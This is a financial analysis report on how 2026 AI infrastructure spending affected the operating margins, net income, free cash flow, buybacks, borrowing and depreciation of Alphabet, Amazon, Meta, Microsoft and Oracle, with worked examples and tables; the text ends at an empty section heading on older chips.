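After the same kind of adjustment, Alphabet's operating margin was 33.9% in each of the first three quarters of 2025. In the first three quarters of 2026, it was 36.1%, 34.0% and 31.8%. The case that AI spending has not reduced Alphabet's margin was therefore strong in the spring but is considerably weaker now.

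Alphabet's management named a Commission fine among the reasons for its weak cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. This could be the fine that Alphabet had already charged against profit in 2025, because companies charge a fine when they expect to have to pay it, which may be long before they pay. If Alphabet also charged a new fine to the third quarter of 2026, its underlying operating margin fell by less than two points.

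### Capacity rented from other companies

Renting computing capacity from other companies is one possible cause of the third-quarter fall in Alphabet's operating margin. Alphabet's management had warned that renting would be costly, but a cloud company short of data centers may do it anyway to avoid turning customers away.

Renting servers lowers the operating margin because the price includes the supplier's profit and borrowing costs. The renter records the full price as an operating expense, whereas a company that borrows to buy its own servers deducts the interest only after calculating operating income.

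A company's operating margin can fall while its operating income rises. For example, a cloud business with revenue of $90 billion and a margin of 36% might rent capacity for $8.5 billion and sell the use of it for $10 billion. Its operating income would rise from $32.4 billion to $33.9 billion, but its margin would fall to 33.9% because revenue would grow to $100 billion.

This does not appear to have been the main cause at Alphabet, because it should have reduced Cloud's margin. That margin rose from 35.6% in the second quarter to 36.2% in the third, according to the Japanese investment blog Lounge Toritaro's *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算* (2026). The added revenue does show a faint sign of pressure. Over the year to the third quarter, 48 cents of each added dollar of Cloud revenue became operating income, but only 39 cents did between the second and third quarters. Rented capacity could explain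 the difference, as could sales of TPU systems, since hardware usually has lower margins than services.

The fall came from outside Cloud and Other Bets. Excluding those two segments, Alphabet's operating income fell from $33.8 billion in the second quarter to $31.5 billion in the third, although Google Services revenue grew by $1.8 billion. Either the Google Services margin fell, the Alphabet-level loss grew, or both.

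Rented capacity may still have played a part. If Alphabet used it to train Gemini or to run AI features in search, it would have recorded the expense under Alphabet-level activities or Google Services, and Cloud's margin would not have been affected. The figures are therefore consistent with the warning, but they are only indirect evidence for it, because a fine, a bad quarter for advertising or higher pay could have produced the same figures.

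The effect is easier to see at Meta, which names payments to outside cloud providers among the main reasons for its rising expenses and has little cloud revenue to offset them. Amazon listed Meta among the customers that had signed new agreements with Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, since its previous results. When Meta rents a server from AWS, the payment lowers Meta's margin and adds to the revenue of a business with a much higher margin than the rest of Amazon. Some of the contrast between Meta and the cloud companies therefore comes from profit moving from Meta to those companies.

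### Amazon

Amazon (2026) described its third-quarter operating margin of 13.9% as its highest ever. The year-earlier margin was 9.7%, but it was lowered by a $2.5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission and $1.8 billion of severance (Amazon, 2025). Without those charges, it would have been 12.0%, and the increase would have been about two percentage points instead of 4.2.

The trend was the same in earlier quarters. Amazon's operating income was $23.9 billion on sales of $181.5 billion in the first quarter (Amazon, 2026) and $27.5 billion on $200.6 billion in the second (Amazon, 2026). Its operating margins were 13.2% and 13.7%, up from 11.8% and 11.4% a year earlier.

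AWS's operating margin rose to 38.7% in the third quarter from about 35% a year earlier. Its operating income grew by $6.4 billion, from $11.4 billion on revenue of $33.0 billion to $17.8 billion on revenue of $46.0 billion. Excluding the charges, Amazon's total operating income also grew by $6.4 billion. AWS therefore accounted for all of the company's increase, or slightly less if Amazon included some of the severance in AWS's 2025 results.

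Much of the increase in Amazon's margin came from a shift in sales toward AWS, which earns far more per dollar of revenue than retail does. AWS supplied 23% of Amazon's revenue, up from 18%. If its share had stayed at 18%, and AWS and the rest of the company had each earned their 2026 margins, Amazon's overall margin would have been about 12.5%. The timing of Prime Day, a large annual sale, exaggerated the shift. Amazon held it in the third quarter in 2025 but moved it to the second quarter in most large countries in 2026, which removed low-margin retail sales from the 2026 period.

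Unlike Alphabet, Amazon has no separate line for shared AI research, and its three segments (North America, International and AWS) add up to its total operating income. AWS's margin is therefore better evidence than Google Cloud's that selling AI computing is profitable, at least while much of the equipment Amazon has bought has yet to enter service.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's operating margin was the highest of the five and still rising. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release gives operating income of $45.9 billion on revenue of $92.3 billion for the third quarter of calendar 2026, a margin of 49.8%, up from 48.9% a year earlier. Operating income grew by 21% and revenue by 19%.

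The cost of AI is visible in Microsoft's gross margin, which is calculated before operating expenses are deducted. The gross margin of Microsoft Cloud, which includes Azure and the online version of Office, fell from 71% in the year to June 2024 to 69% in the following year and 67% in the last quarter of 2025. Microsoft attributed the decline mainly to its growing AI infrastructure. AI computing costs more to provide than Office does, which reduces the gross profit on each dollar of cloud revenue.

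Microsoft's operating margin rose anyway, from 44.6% in the year to June 2024 to 45.6% in the year to June 2025, because other expenses grew more slowly than revenue. The gross margin for the whole company slipped from 69.8% to 68.8%, but spending on research, marketing and administration fell from 25.1% of revenue to 23.2%.

Microsoft's operating margin has not fallen, even though its cloud gross margin has declined steadily. AI made the cloud business less profitable per dollar of sales, and Microsoft made up for it by holding down its other costs. Without AI, the operating margin would have been even higher, unless Microsoft would have been less strict about costs in that case.

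Microsoft now reports its results in two segments, "Agents and Infra" and "Devices and Consumer". *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (杨, 2026) puts the operating income of Agents and Infra at $40.6 billion on revenue of $76.8 billion, a margin of about 53%. But that segment combines Azure with Office subscriptions and server licenses, so its margin is a poor measure of the return on AI.

Microsoft's operating margin also excludes some of the cost of AI. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, which made heavy losses while it developed the models that Microsoft sells. Microsoft recorded its share of those losses below operating income, as a loss on an investment. Alphabet and Meta deduct the cost of developing their own models before operating income. In the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reduced its net income by $3.09 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue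 rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). This was about 4% of Microsoft's revenue for the quarter, though the figure is after tax and a company that owned the research outright would have a different tax bill.

### Oracle

Oracle's operating margin rose by about six points in a year, even though it builds data centers on a very large scale for its size. Operating income was $6.73 billion on revenue of $19.35 billion in the quarter that ended in August, as 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)AI豪赌迎来回报！* (2026) reported. Operating income had grown by 57% and revenue by 30% from a year earlier.

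Demand was strong. Oracle's revenue from cloud infrastructure, which includes renting out AI computing, grew by 121% to $7.4 billion. In *甲骨文电话会*, an account of Oracle's call with analysts, 龙 reported that customers renewing contracts for AI chips were paying 20% more than before, and that 97.9% of the chips were in use. A company needs high prices and full use to keep rising depreciation from reducing its margin.

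But the six points probably overstate the improvement. Oracle's operating income is calculated after subtracting restructuring costs and the amortization of software and customer contracts from companies it bought years ago, which have little to do with its current cloud business. The amortization has been shrinking as those assets age, and this raises the reported margin even if AI is no more profitable than before.

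Oracle (2026) also reported that its standard earnings per share rose by 55%. Adjusted earnings per share, which leave out those two costs and share-based pay, rose by 30%, the same as revenue. Earnings per share also depend on interest, tax and the number of shares, so they measure the operating margin only indirectly. Still, if the core business had become much more profitable, the adjusted figure should have grown faster than revenue, unless rising interest on Oracle's debt absorbed the difference.

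Oracle delivered about three times as much AI computing capacity to customers in this quarter as in the one before. The quarter includes only part of the revenue and depreciation from that capacity, so the margin on the finished data centers is not yet known. Over the same period, revenue from software, which is more profitable than renting out chips, fell by 3%. If AI computing keeps growing faster than software, the change in mix will pull Oracle's margin down. At Amazon, by contrast, the cloud business is more profitable than the company's other businesses.

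### Why net income is a poor guide

Headlines usually report net income, which was misleading at most of these companies in the third quarter of 2026. At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, net income and operating income moved in opposite directions.

| Change from a year earlier | Operating income | Net income | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | +30% | −24% | Loss on shares it owns, after a gain in 2025 |
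| Amazon | +61% | −2% | Gain on its stake in Anthropic in 2025 |
| Meta | −37% | +264% | Large tax charge in 2025 |
| Microsoft | +21% | +32% | Loss on its stake in OpenAI in 2025 |
| Oracle | +57% | +60% | Little difference |

Meta is the most extreme case. Its net margin almost tripled in the third quarter of 2026, from 5% to 15%, while its operating margin halved. The net margin rose because a one-time tax charge of $15.93 billion had reduced net income in the third quarter of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Reported net income almost quadrupled, but without that charge it would have fallen by almost half. Removing the legal settlement from the 2026 figure as well gives earnings per share of $7.40, up 2% from $7.25 a year earlier.

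Alphabet's net margin reached 94% in the second quarter because of gains on its shares in other companies, which came to $99 billion before tax. Without them, and at the same tax rate, net income would have been about $32 billion, or 27% of revenue. Very little of the gain was money that Alphabet could spend on data centers. In its cash flow statement for the first half of the year, the company subtracted $135.8 billion of gains on securities from net income in calculating the cash that the business produced.

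Alphabet's loss on such shares in the third quarter, which followed a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier, reduced net income by $6.7 billion after tax, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026). Operating income, which reflects most of the cost of AI, rose by 30%. A reader who saw only that net income fell by 24% while capital expenditure doubled might well attribute the fall to AI spending.

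Some of these gains and losses are related to AI. Amazon recorded $9.5 billion of gains on its stake in Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 because investors valued the AI developer more highly. The AI boom can therefore raise a company's net income through its investments while research spending and depreciation lower its operating margin. If investors became less optimistic about AI, net income would fall quickly as companies marked down their stakes, but depreciation on the servers they had already bought would continue for years.

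## Where the cash for AI investment comes from

The largest AI spenders have paid for about two-thirds of their extra investment in 2026 out of growing operating cash flow and canceled share buybacks. The rest has come from savings, loans and new shares. In the first nine months of the year, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together generated a record $542.9 billion of operating cash flow and spent $556.9 billion on capital expenditure. Their free cash flow fell to -$14.0 billion, from $143.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Reuters calculated these totals from company reports and LSEG data, according to 东方财富网's *回购金额骤降83%！微软、谷歌、亚马逊、Meta、甲骨文曝出大消息* (2026). Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, noted that the five companies' capital expenditure had never before exceeded their operating cash flow in data going back to 2011.

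At five large technology companies, including Microsoft, operating cash flow grew by 29% over the year while capital expenditure doubled, according to *微软等五大科技巨头因AI开支大砍八成回购 股东回报比例创至少15年新低* (李, 2026). These figures imply that the companies spent about $279 billion more on capital expenditure than in the first nine months of 2025. The table shows where the extra money came from.

| Source of the extra capital expenditure | $ billion | Share |
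|---|---|---|
| Higher operating cash flow | 122 | 44% |
| Lower dividends and buybacks | 65 | 23% |
| Less saving, more borrowing and more share sales | 92 | 33% |

The last row is the change in the cash left after the companies paid for equipment and paid their shareholders, from a surplus of about $28 billion in 2025 to a shortfall of about $65 billion in 2026. The split is only arithmetic, because nobody can trace a particular dollar of revenue to a particular server, but it shows how much each source changed.

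Operating cash flow, in the first row, is what remains after companies pay for rented computing and most salaries, so it would have grown more slowly if they had sacrificed a lot of current profit. Its 29% growth is consistent with operating margins, which have held up at most of the five companies, although lower tax payments also contributed to the growth.

### Free cash flow at each company

The strain on cash flow varies widely between companies. All figures except Oracle's are for the third quarter of 2026 and come from 龙. Oracle's are for its financial year to May 2026 and come from Brandsit's *The AI boom is putting a strain on Big Tech's cash flow*.

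| | Free cash flow, $ billion | What the company subtracts from operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −33.5 | Purchases of property and equipment, less proceeds from sales and incentives |
| Alphabet | −9.1 | Purchases of property and equipment |
| Meta | −2.1 | Purchases, plus principal repaid on finance leases |
| Microsoft | +18.6 | Purchases of property and equipment |
| Oracle (full year) | −23.7 | Capital expenditure |

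Amazon's shortfall in that one quarter was more than twice the five companies' combined deficit for nine months. Much of Amazon's cash arrives during the holiday shopping season, so a quarter outside it can look unusually weak. But its free cash flow over 12 months, which includes a holiday season, was negative $42.4 billion.

Oracle's position is the weakest relative to its size. It generated $32 billion of operating cash flow in the year and spent $55.7 billion on capital expenditure, or $1.74 for every dollar it generated. Alphabet spent $1.21 for every dollar it generated in the third quarter.

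Microsoft's free cash flow is much smaller if capital expenditure includes finance leases. In the third quarter, Microsoft paid $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment, but its capital expenditure including finance leases was $45.2 billion. It pays for finance leases over many years, so most of their cost is missing from the quarter's free cash flow. Microsoft's operating cash flow was $58 billion. Using the larger capital expenditure figure would reduce free cash flow from $18.6 billion to $12.8 billion and raise capital expenditure from 68% to 78% of operating cash flow.

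The choice also affects industry totals. Fitzgerald puts the combined third-quarter capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier. Microsoft's leases probably explain most of the difference between his total and the $202.9 billion mentioned earlier.

Microsoft would have a surplus on either definition, helped by other companies' delays in handing over computing capacity. The delays kept its spending for the quarter, including leases, below the roughly $50 billion it had planned. It expects to spend more than $50 billion in the next quarter.

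Alphabet's free cash flow is likely to get worse before the year ends. It was negative $5.9 billion in the second quarter, the first negative figure since the company went public, according to Siebert's *Empty Wallet*. Analysts had expected it to stay positive for 2026 as a whole, according to the Financial Times' *Big Tech’s $725bn AI spending spree*. After nine months it stood at about negative $4.8 billion, and Alphabet's guidance implies another $63–73 billion of capital expenditure in the fourth quarter. To finish the year above zero, Alphabet would need at least $68 billion of operating cash flow in that quarter, compared with $42.3 billion in the third.

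### Buybacks, loans and new shares

The five companies returned $13.6 billion to shareholders by buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2026, down 83% from $81.8 billion. They raised dividends from $33.9 billion to $37 billion. Investors treat a dividend as a lasting promise and often punish a company for cutting it, but a company can stop buying back shares without announcing anything.

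Alphabet and Meta accounted for nearly all of the fall in buybacks. 李 reported that the two companies bought back $66.5 billion of shares in the first nine months of 2025 and none in the same months of 2026. Microsoft made almost all of the remaining buybacks, but it also reduced them, from $5.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $4.4 billion a year later. Buybacks by the five companies had peaked at $50 billion in the last quarter of 2021, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

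The next table compares the first half of 2025 with the first half of 2026 at Alphabet and Meta, using their cash flow statements.

| $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: operating cash flow | 63.9 | 84.9 |
| Alphabet: capital expenditure | 39.6 | 80.6 |
| Alphabet: buybacks | 28.3 | 0 |
| Alphabet: dividends | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Alphabet: new debt | 31.4 | 56.2 |
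| Alphabet: debt repaid | 18.4 | 5.3 |
| Alphabet: common and preferred stock sold | 0 | 49.6 |
| Meta: buybacks | 22.9 | 0 |
| Meta: new debt | 0 | 24.9 |

In the first half of 2026, Alphabet's operating cash flow exceeded its capital expenditure by $4.3 billion, so it did not need money from lenders or new shareholders to pay for its data centers. It still raised about $100 billion from them, after debt repayments. It spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions and intangible assets, about $20 billion on stakes in companies whose shares do not trade publicly, and $12.1 billion on payments connected with employees' share awards. It added about $35 billion to its bank balances and securities, which it could spend later. Some of the acquisitions and stakes may also be AI investments, but they do not count as capital expenditure.

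In the third quarter, Alphabet again raised more than it needed to cover its shortfall. It raised another $41 billion or so, about $12.4 billion of it from selling shares and the rest from debt, while its free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion. Raising money well before it needs it makes sense because Alphabet has told analysts its capital expenditure will rise significantly in 2027. Meta also raised money early, on a smaller scale, borrowing in the first half of the year before its free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter.

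Alphabet's reported reserves are larger than the cash it has set aside. Its cash and marketable securities rose by $115.6 billion in six months, to $242.5 billion, but only about $35 billion of the increase was new money. Most of the rest must have come from listed shares that rose in value or private stakes that became tradable. Alphabet could sell those shares to pay for servers, but their price might fall just when it needed the money, because a slump in technology shares would probably also make it harder to borrow.

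The stock Alphabet sold in June included mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and later converts into ordinary shares. Alphabet raised $19.1 billion this way at a dividend rate of 6.25%, or about $1.2 billion a year. Like interest, this dividend does not affect the operating margin.

Amazon pays no dividend and has not bought back shares since 2022, so it had no payouts to cancel and had to cover its shortfall from reserves, asset sales or outside money. In November 2025, for example, it sold $15 billion of bonds. Microsoft is also borrowing, although its operations still generate enough cash to cover its spending. On October 29, 2026, it priced $25 billion of bonds, its first sale of dollar bonds since 2017. Oracle announced plans to raise $45–50 billion through debt and share issues, more than its operations generated in cash in its last financial year.

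A canceled buyback does not by itself make shareholders poorer, because they still own the company that kept the cash. Whether they gain or lose depends on whether the data centers earn more than the buybacks would have been worth to them. But canceling buybacks affects earnings per share immediately. Alphabet's buybacks reduced its share count by 9.5% between the end of 2020 and the end of 2025, which added about 2% a year to earnings per share, according to figures from the bank ING that 李 cited. In the first half of 2026 the share count rose by 1.2%. Profit now has to grow faster to produce the same increase in earnings per share, even as depreciation rises.

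### Taxes, fines and inventories

Several temporary effects distort these cash flow figures, some raising them and others lowering them. One of the largest comes from a US tax law enacted in July 2025, which lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers from taxable income in the year it enters service. The law also lets them immediately deduct the cost of research done in the United States.

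In the worked example at the start of this report, a company bought $24 billion of servers with a useful life of six years. At the federal tax rate of 21%, deducting the full cost at once saves $5.0 billion of tax in the first year. Deducting it evenly over six years would save $0.84 billion a year. The total saving is the same, so the immediate deduction works like an interest-free loan from the government, which the company repays through higher taxes in later years. As long as the company buys more equipment every year, new deductions replace the old ones. Its tax payments rise when that spending slows.

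Alphabet appears to have paid about $5.6 billion in cash taxes in the first half of 2026, down from about $17.0 billion in the first half of 2025, even though its operating income rose. The 2026 figure is its $41.4 billion tax expense minus $27.5 billion in deferred tax and an $8.3 billion increase in tax owed but not yet paid. The 2025 figure is calculated the same way.

The tax law does not explain all of the $27.5 billion in deferred tax. Alphabet recorded $135.8 billion of gains on shares and other securities, and a company generally owes no tax on such gains until it sells. At a 21% tax rate, those gains alone would have produced about $28.5 billion of deferred tax. That deferral provided no extra cash, because it only offsets a tax expense recorded on gains that brought in no cash. The fall of about $11 billion in estimated tax payments did help pay for data centers, and it probably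 reflects both the new deductions and differences in when payments were due. Had Alphabet paid as much tax as a year earlier, its free cash flow for the half would have been about negative $7 billion instead of positive $4.3 billion.

The law lowered the taxes Meta expected to pay but also reduced its reported profit. Under the law, Meta could no longer count on using some tax benefits it had already recorded as assets. Writing them down caused the $15.93 billion non-cash charge in the third quarter of 2025 and raised the effective tax rate to 87%, compared with 24% a year later, according to Meta.

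Alphabet's third quarter of 2026 also included a $5.2 billion payment for a European Union fine, which was unrelated to AI. Without it, free cash flow would have been about negative $3.9 billion. The payment was more than the $3.5 billion that Alphabet charged against profit for a fine a year earlier, so it cannot have been for that fine alone.

Inventories of AI computers are harder to classify, because each system turns into cash after a sale, but a growing hardware business needs more stock every quarter. Alphabet's inventories, which include the TPU systems it builds for customers, grew by $7.6 billion in the first half of 2026, to $10.0 billion. If they grew at the same pace in the third quarter, that growth and the fine would together account for all of Alphabet's negative free cash flow. Its underlying cash flow still may not have been healthy, because low tax payments and equipment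 it had received but not yet paid for were also raising free cash flow.

Meta probably still had to pay most of its settlement over teenagers' safety at the end of September. The $9.89 billion charge for the settlement reduced its third-quarter operating income, but its operating cash flow was $32.8 billion, slightly more than in the second quarter.

### Shareholders, lenders and rating agencies

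Investors reacted badly both times Alphabet reported negative quarterly cash flow. After the July report, an index of the seven largest technology companies fell 4.8% in its worst day since April 2025, according to Fortune (2026). After the next report, Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on October 29, their largest one-day fall since the company went public.

That fall took about $500 billion off Alphabet's market value, more than 50 times the quarter's cash shortfall, so investors must have been reacting to something much bigger than one quarter's cash. AsiaOne's *Cash is king as investors draw new battle lines* (2026) noted that revenue from Google search had grown by 12%, when analysts expected 14.7%. Search provides much of the money for Alphabet's AI spending, and AI chatbots compete with it, so a slowdown there would hurt Alphabet even if it spent nothing on AI. The share price alone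 therefore doesn't show how much of the fall came from worries about search and how much from worries about AI spending.

Oracle's shares provide somewhat clearer evidence. They rose by nearly 11% in a day after the company said that it planned to limit outside financing and expected positive cash flow in the second half of its 2028 financial year. Oracle's free cash flow was deeply negative at the time, so investors were rewarding a promise to rely less on outside financing. Microsoft's shares also rose in early trading after it reported nearly $10 billion more free cash flow than analysts had forecast, though its cloud business had beaten forecasts too.

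Some specialists doubt that cash flow moves these shares. Mark Schilsky of JPMorgan told clients that investors care "so much more about EPS than FCF" (earnings per share than free cash flow), Ehsan reported. But free cash flow affects earnings per share, because a company with no spare cash cannot buy back shares and may have to issue new ones. Ehren Stanhope of the investment firm Franklin Templeton said that companies returned a growing part of their surplus to investors for 15 years, and may now increasingly ask them for capital.

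The rating agency S&P Global Ratings expects the cash shortfall to last. It forecasts that free operating cash flow at a group of six companies, the five largest spenders and SpaceX, will be negative in 2026 and 2027 and will not recover until 2029. The agency is watching whether AI earns money, whether demand lasts, whether companies build too much, and how many of their contracts work like debt.

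A company with a forecast of negative cash flow may still be able to repay its debts, and lenders have shown little fear of the strongest borrowers. Alphabet has a bond that matures in 2126. Its long-term debt more than doubled in six months, from $46.5 billion to $98.2 billion, but the new total equals only about seven months of operating cash flow at the first-half rate. At an assumed interest rate of 5%, the added debt would cost about $2.6 billion a year, while Alphabet earns about $40 billion of operating income a quarter.

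An analyst quoted by the Financial Times made a similar argument for the group, saying that borrowing to cover a brief shortfall is less dangerous for these companies because their finances were healthy when the building boom began. The argument is convincing for Alphabet and Microsoft but less so for Oracle. It also depends on the shortfall being brief, but under S&P's forecast it would last about three years.

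### Building for contracted demand

The main defense of negative free cash flow is that it is normal for a company building to meet demand. A company pays for a data center before earning income from it, so a growing builder can run out of cash even if every project is good.

Suppose a company builds a data center for $10 billion, then earns $3 billion a year from a customer, after running costs, for the next five years. The project returns $15 billion in total. If the company builds one such center every year, its free cash flow is negative $10 billion in the first year, negative $7 billion in the second, and positive by the fifth. If it instead doubles the number it builds each year, free cash flow falls to negative $17 billion in the second year and negative $31 billion in the third, even though each project is just as profitable.

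The five largest spenders doubled their capital expenditure over the past year, so they are closer to the second case. Their cash flow would look much the same at first if the projects were bad. Telling good projects from bad ones requires evidence about future income, which is why the companies emphasize their order backlogs. Microsoft's backlog of $677 billion was 73% larger than a year earlier.

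The large backlogs secure less future revenue than their size suggests. Alphabet expects at least slightly more than half of Google Cloud's $561 billion backlog to become revenue within two years, or about $140 billion a year. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue was already equivalent to $123 billion a year, so at that minimum the contracts secure roughly the present level of sales and a little growth. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled over the past year. If Alphabet is building for growth near that pace, much of the new capacity is for customers who have not yet signed or for Google's own products.

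Who signed the contracts matters too, because a few AI developers that need outside funding account for a large part of the backlogs. A company that can turn down large orders is in a stronger position than one that needs them to justify what it has already built. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts "I want the breadth" and said Microsoft might sell capacity to very large customers if the price was right, but would otherwise be patient and build up a wider range of business, AsiaOne reported.

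Others defend the spending without relying on contracts. Jeremy Saltzberg of Check Capital, which owns Alphabet shares, argued that Alphabet has to spend heavily to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and called the AI race "a sport of kings". He may be right that Alphabet has to spend the money, but the spending could still earn a poor return.

Advisor Perspectives pointed out that capital spending comes in cycles and that the technology sector as a whole still has positive free cash flow, which analysts expect to grow by 47% in 2026. But the sector's figures are a poor guide to the finances of the largest AI spenders. Standard stock market classifications put Alphabet and Meta under communication services and Amazon under consumer companies, so the technology sector excludes three of the five largest spenders. It also includes the chipmakers that receive much of the money they spend.

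Forecasts of when income will catch up with spending have been too optimistic so far. In July, Reuters calculated from analysts' estimates that by 2027 the five companies' capital expenditure would exceed the cash they generated, but it had already done so by the end of September 2026. Under the same estimates, annual operating cash flow would rise by about $340 billion between 2025 and 2027 and capital expenditure by about $534 billion, or $1.57 of added spending for each added dollar of cash.

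Meta has little cloud revenue, so it cannot justify its spending with a backlog of customer contracts as fully as the large cloud providers can. Its free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion to negative $2.1 billion in a year. That shortfall is smaller than Amazon's, but no customer has signed a contract to pay for most of what Meta is building. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, described investors as increasingly wary of data center spending after Meta's shares fell on results that had at first looked strong. Meta will have to recover the money through better advertising and new products such as Muse.

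## Whether reported margins understate the cost of AI

Today's margins leave out much of the cost of the AI infrastructure that the largest spenders have already bought or ordered. Most of that cost is missing because ordinary accounting spreads the cost of equipment over the years a company uses it. Critics also say that companies spread it over too many years. The record of older chips is evidence against the harshest version of that criticism, but it does not show how long the chips bought in 2025 and 2026 will earn money. The five largest spenders have also signed about $1.3 trillion of leases that have not started, so almost none of that cost has reduced their profits yet.

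### How far depreciation lags behind spending

A short formula gives the size of the lag. Suppose a company's capital expenditure has grown at a steady continuous rate g, and everything it buys lasts L years. Each year it deducts 1/L of everything it bought in the past L years. Its purchases s years ago were e^(−gs) times as large as today's. Adding up L years of such purchases and dividing by L gives:

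depreciation ÷ current capital expenditure = (1 − e^(−gL)) ÷ (gL)

If growth is 75% a year, g is the natural logarithm of 1.75, or about 0.56. With a six-year asset life, depreciation is then about 29% of current capital expenditure.

| Yearly growth in capital expenditure | Depreciation as % of current capital expenditure, six-year life | Same, three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 42 |
| 75% | 29 | 48 |
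| 40% | 43 | 63 |
| 20% | 61 | 77 |
| 0% | 100 | 100 |

The last row describes a company whose spending has been flat for at least the life of its assets. If a company's spending has only just levelled off after years of 75% growth, its depreciation will keep rising, from 29% of capital expenditure to 45% after one year, 60% after two and 100% after six. Its margin could therefore keep falling for years after it stopped raising its AI budget.

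In the second quarter of 2026, Meta recorded $6.4 billion of depreciation and amortization, about 20% of its $31.1 billion of capital expenditure, which includes principal payments on finance leases. Its capital expenditure was 83% higher than a year earlier, and it spreads the cost of most servers over five and a half years. With that growth rate and lifespan, the formula gives 29%.

Much of the gap comes from buildings. At that growth rate, depreciation on buildings with a 25-year life is only about 7% of current spending on them. If 60% of Meta's spending went to servers and 40% to buildings, the formula would put depreciation at 20% of the combined spending. This matches Meta's actual figure partly by luck, since the formula assumes that spending grew at the same rate every year.

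Depreciation has not started on unfinished sites, which lowers the ratio further. At 75% growth, a six-month wait between payment and first use cuts it by about a quarter.

A single quarter is a noisy measure of the lag between capital expenditure and depreciation. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta's ratio of depreciation to capital expenditure was 30%, because its capital expenditure was only $19.8 billion. Depreciation hardly changed between the two quarters, and the ratio for the half-year was 24%.

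Even that is probably too high, because Meta received more equipment than it paid for. Its property and equipment grew by $49.3 billion in the first half after about $12 billion of depreciation, so it must have added about $62 billion of assets. It paid $49.1 billion in cash for purchases, and unpaid bills and finance leases probably account for most of the difference.

Alphabet's depreciation was $13.6 billion in the first half of 2026, or 17% of its capital expenditure, compared with 24% a year earlier. The gap between what the company spends and what it records as a cost has therefore widened as a share of spending as well as in dollars.

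Depreciation charges are already growing fast. Meta recorded $8.5 billion of depreciation in all of 2022, according to annual report figures quoted by Fortune (2025). It now records that much in about four months. Elder, in *Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem*, reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet could together record more than $680 billion of depreciation over four years.

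Because of this lag, a 2026 margin is a poor forecast of the margin in 2028, even if every company has estimated the useful lives of its assets correctly.

### How long companies expect their servers to last

The five largest spenders have all lengthened the useful lives they assume for servers in recent years, most of them more than once (Cooper 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*). The table combines the policy in Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* with the changes described in Cooper, Elder, Slashdot's *The Accounting Uproar Over How Fast an AI Chip Depreciates*, and Friedman's *The $176 Billion Accounting Question at the Heart of the AI Boom* (2026).

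| | Server life, years | Changes since 2020 and their effect |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 | Up from 3. An extension in 2023 raised that year's earnings guidance by $3 billion |
| Amazon | 5 or 6 | Up from 3 to 6 by 2024, then down to 5 for some equipment in 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 for most servers | Up from 3 to between 4 and 5, then to 5.5 in January 2025. The last change cut depreciation by $2.3 billion in nine months |
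| Microsoft | 6 | Up from 3 |
| Oracle | 5 to 6 | Lengthened |

Meta's 2025 change to its depreciation schedule reduced depreciation by $2.3 billion in the first nine months of that year, when revenue was about $141 billion. This raised its margin for those months by 1.6 percentage points, from about 39.9% to 41.5%. The higher starting point makes the later fall in Meta's margin look slightly steeper, but the change also lowers depreciation in the 2026 results.

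In the same reporting season, Amazon instead shortened the life of some equipment from six years to five because of the faster "pace of technology development", particularly in AI. It recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment it had decided to retire early, Cooper reported.

Alphabet announced no change to its six-year depreciation policy in its report for the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft's move from depreciating its buildings over 15 years to depreciating them over 25 would lower the yearly charge on a $16 billion building from $1.07 billion to $0.64 billion.

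### Burry's $176 billion

Michael Burry criticized these useful lives on X in November 2025, calling the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". According to the National Law Review, his $176 billion estimate is the difference between depreciation for 2026–2028 calculated with the useful lives the companies report and with the two to three years he considers realistic.

Spread evenly over three years, $176 billion is about $59 billion a year. The five companies' combined revenue in the latest quarter annualizes to about $2 trillion, so the estimate equals roughly three percentage points of margin. Burry expects the effect to be much larger at some companies than at others. He thinks it will inflate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta by 2028, according to The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech's Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings*.

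He made the estimate before the companies settled their 2026 spending. In January, for example, Meta expected capital expenditure of $115–135 billion for the year, and by July it expected $130–145 billion. The same method would now give a larger estimate.

The next table applies three server lives to the worked example at the start of this report. A company with $100 billion of revenue and a 35% margin buys $24 billion of servers and $16 billion of buildings. Its revenue stays flat and it buys nothing more.

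| Server life | Yearly charge for servers | Margin in years 1–3 | Margin in year 5 | Server cost still on the balance sheet after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $4 billion | 30.4% | 30.4% | $12 billion |
| 4 years | $6 billion | 28.4% | 34.4% | $6 billion |
| 3 years | $8 billion | 26.4% | 34.4% | none |

If the company bought $24 billion of servers every year, the yearly charge would eventually reach $24 billion under any of the three schedules, in the third year with a three-year life and in the sixth with a six-year life. The choice of useful life therefore affects the charge most while spending is rising. The first table shows that when spending grows 75% a year, shortening the life from six years to three would raise depreciation from 29% of current capital expenditure to 48%.

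### The evidence on older chips

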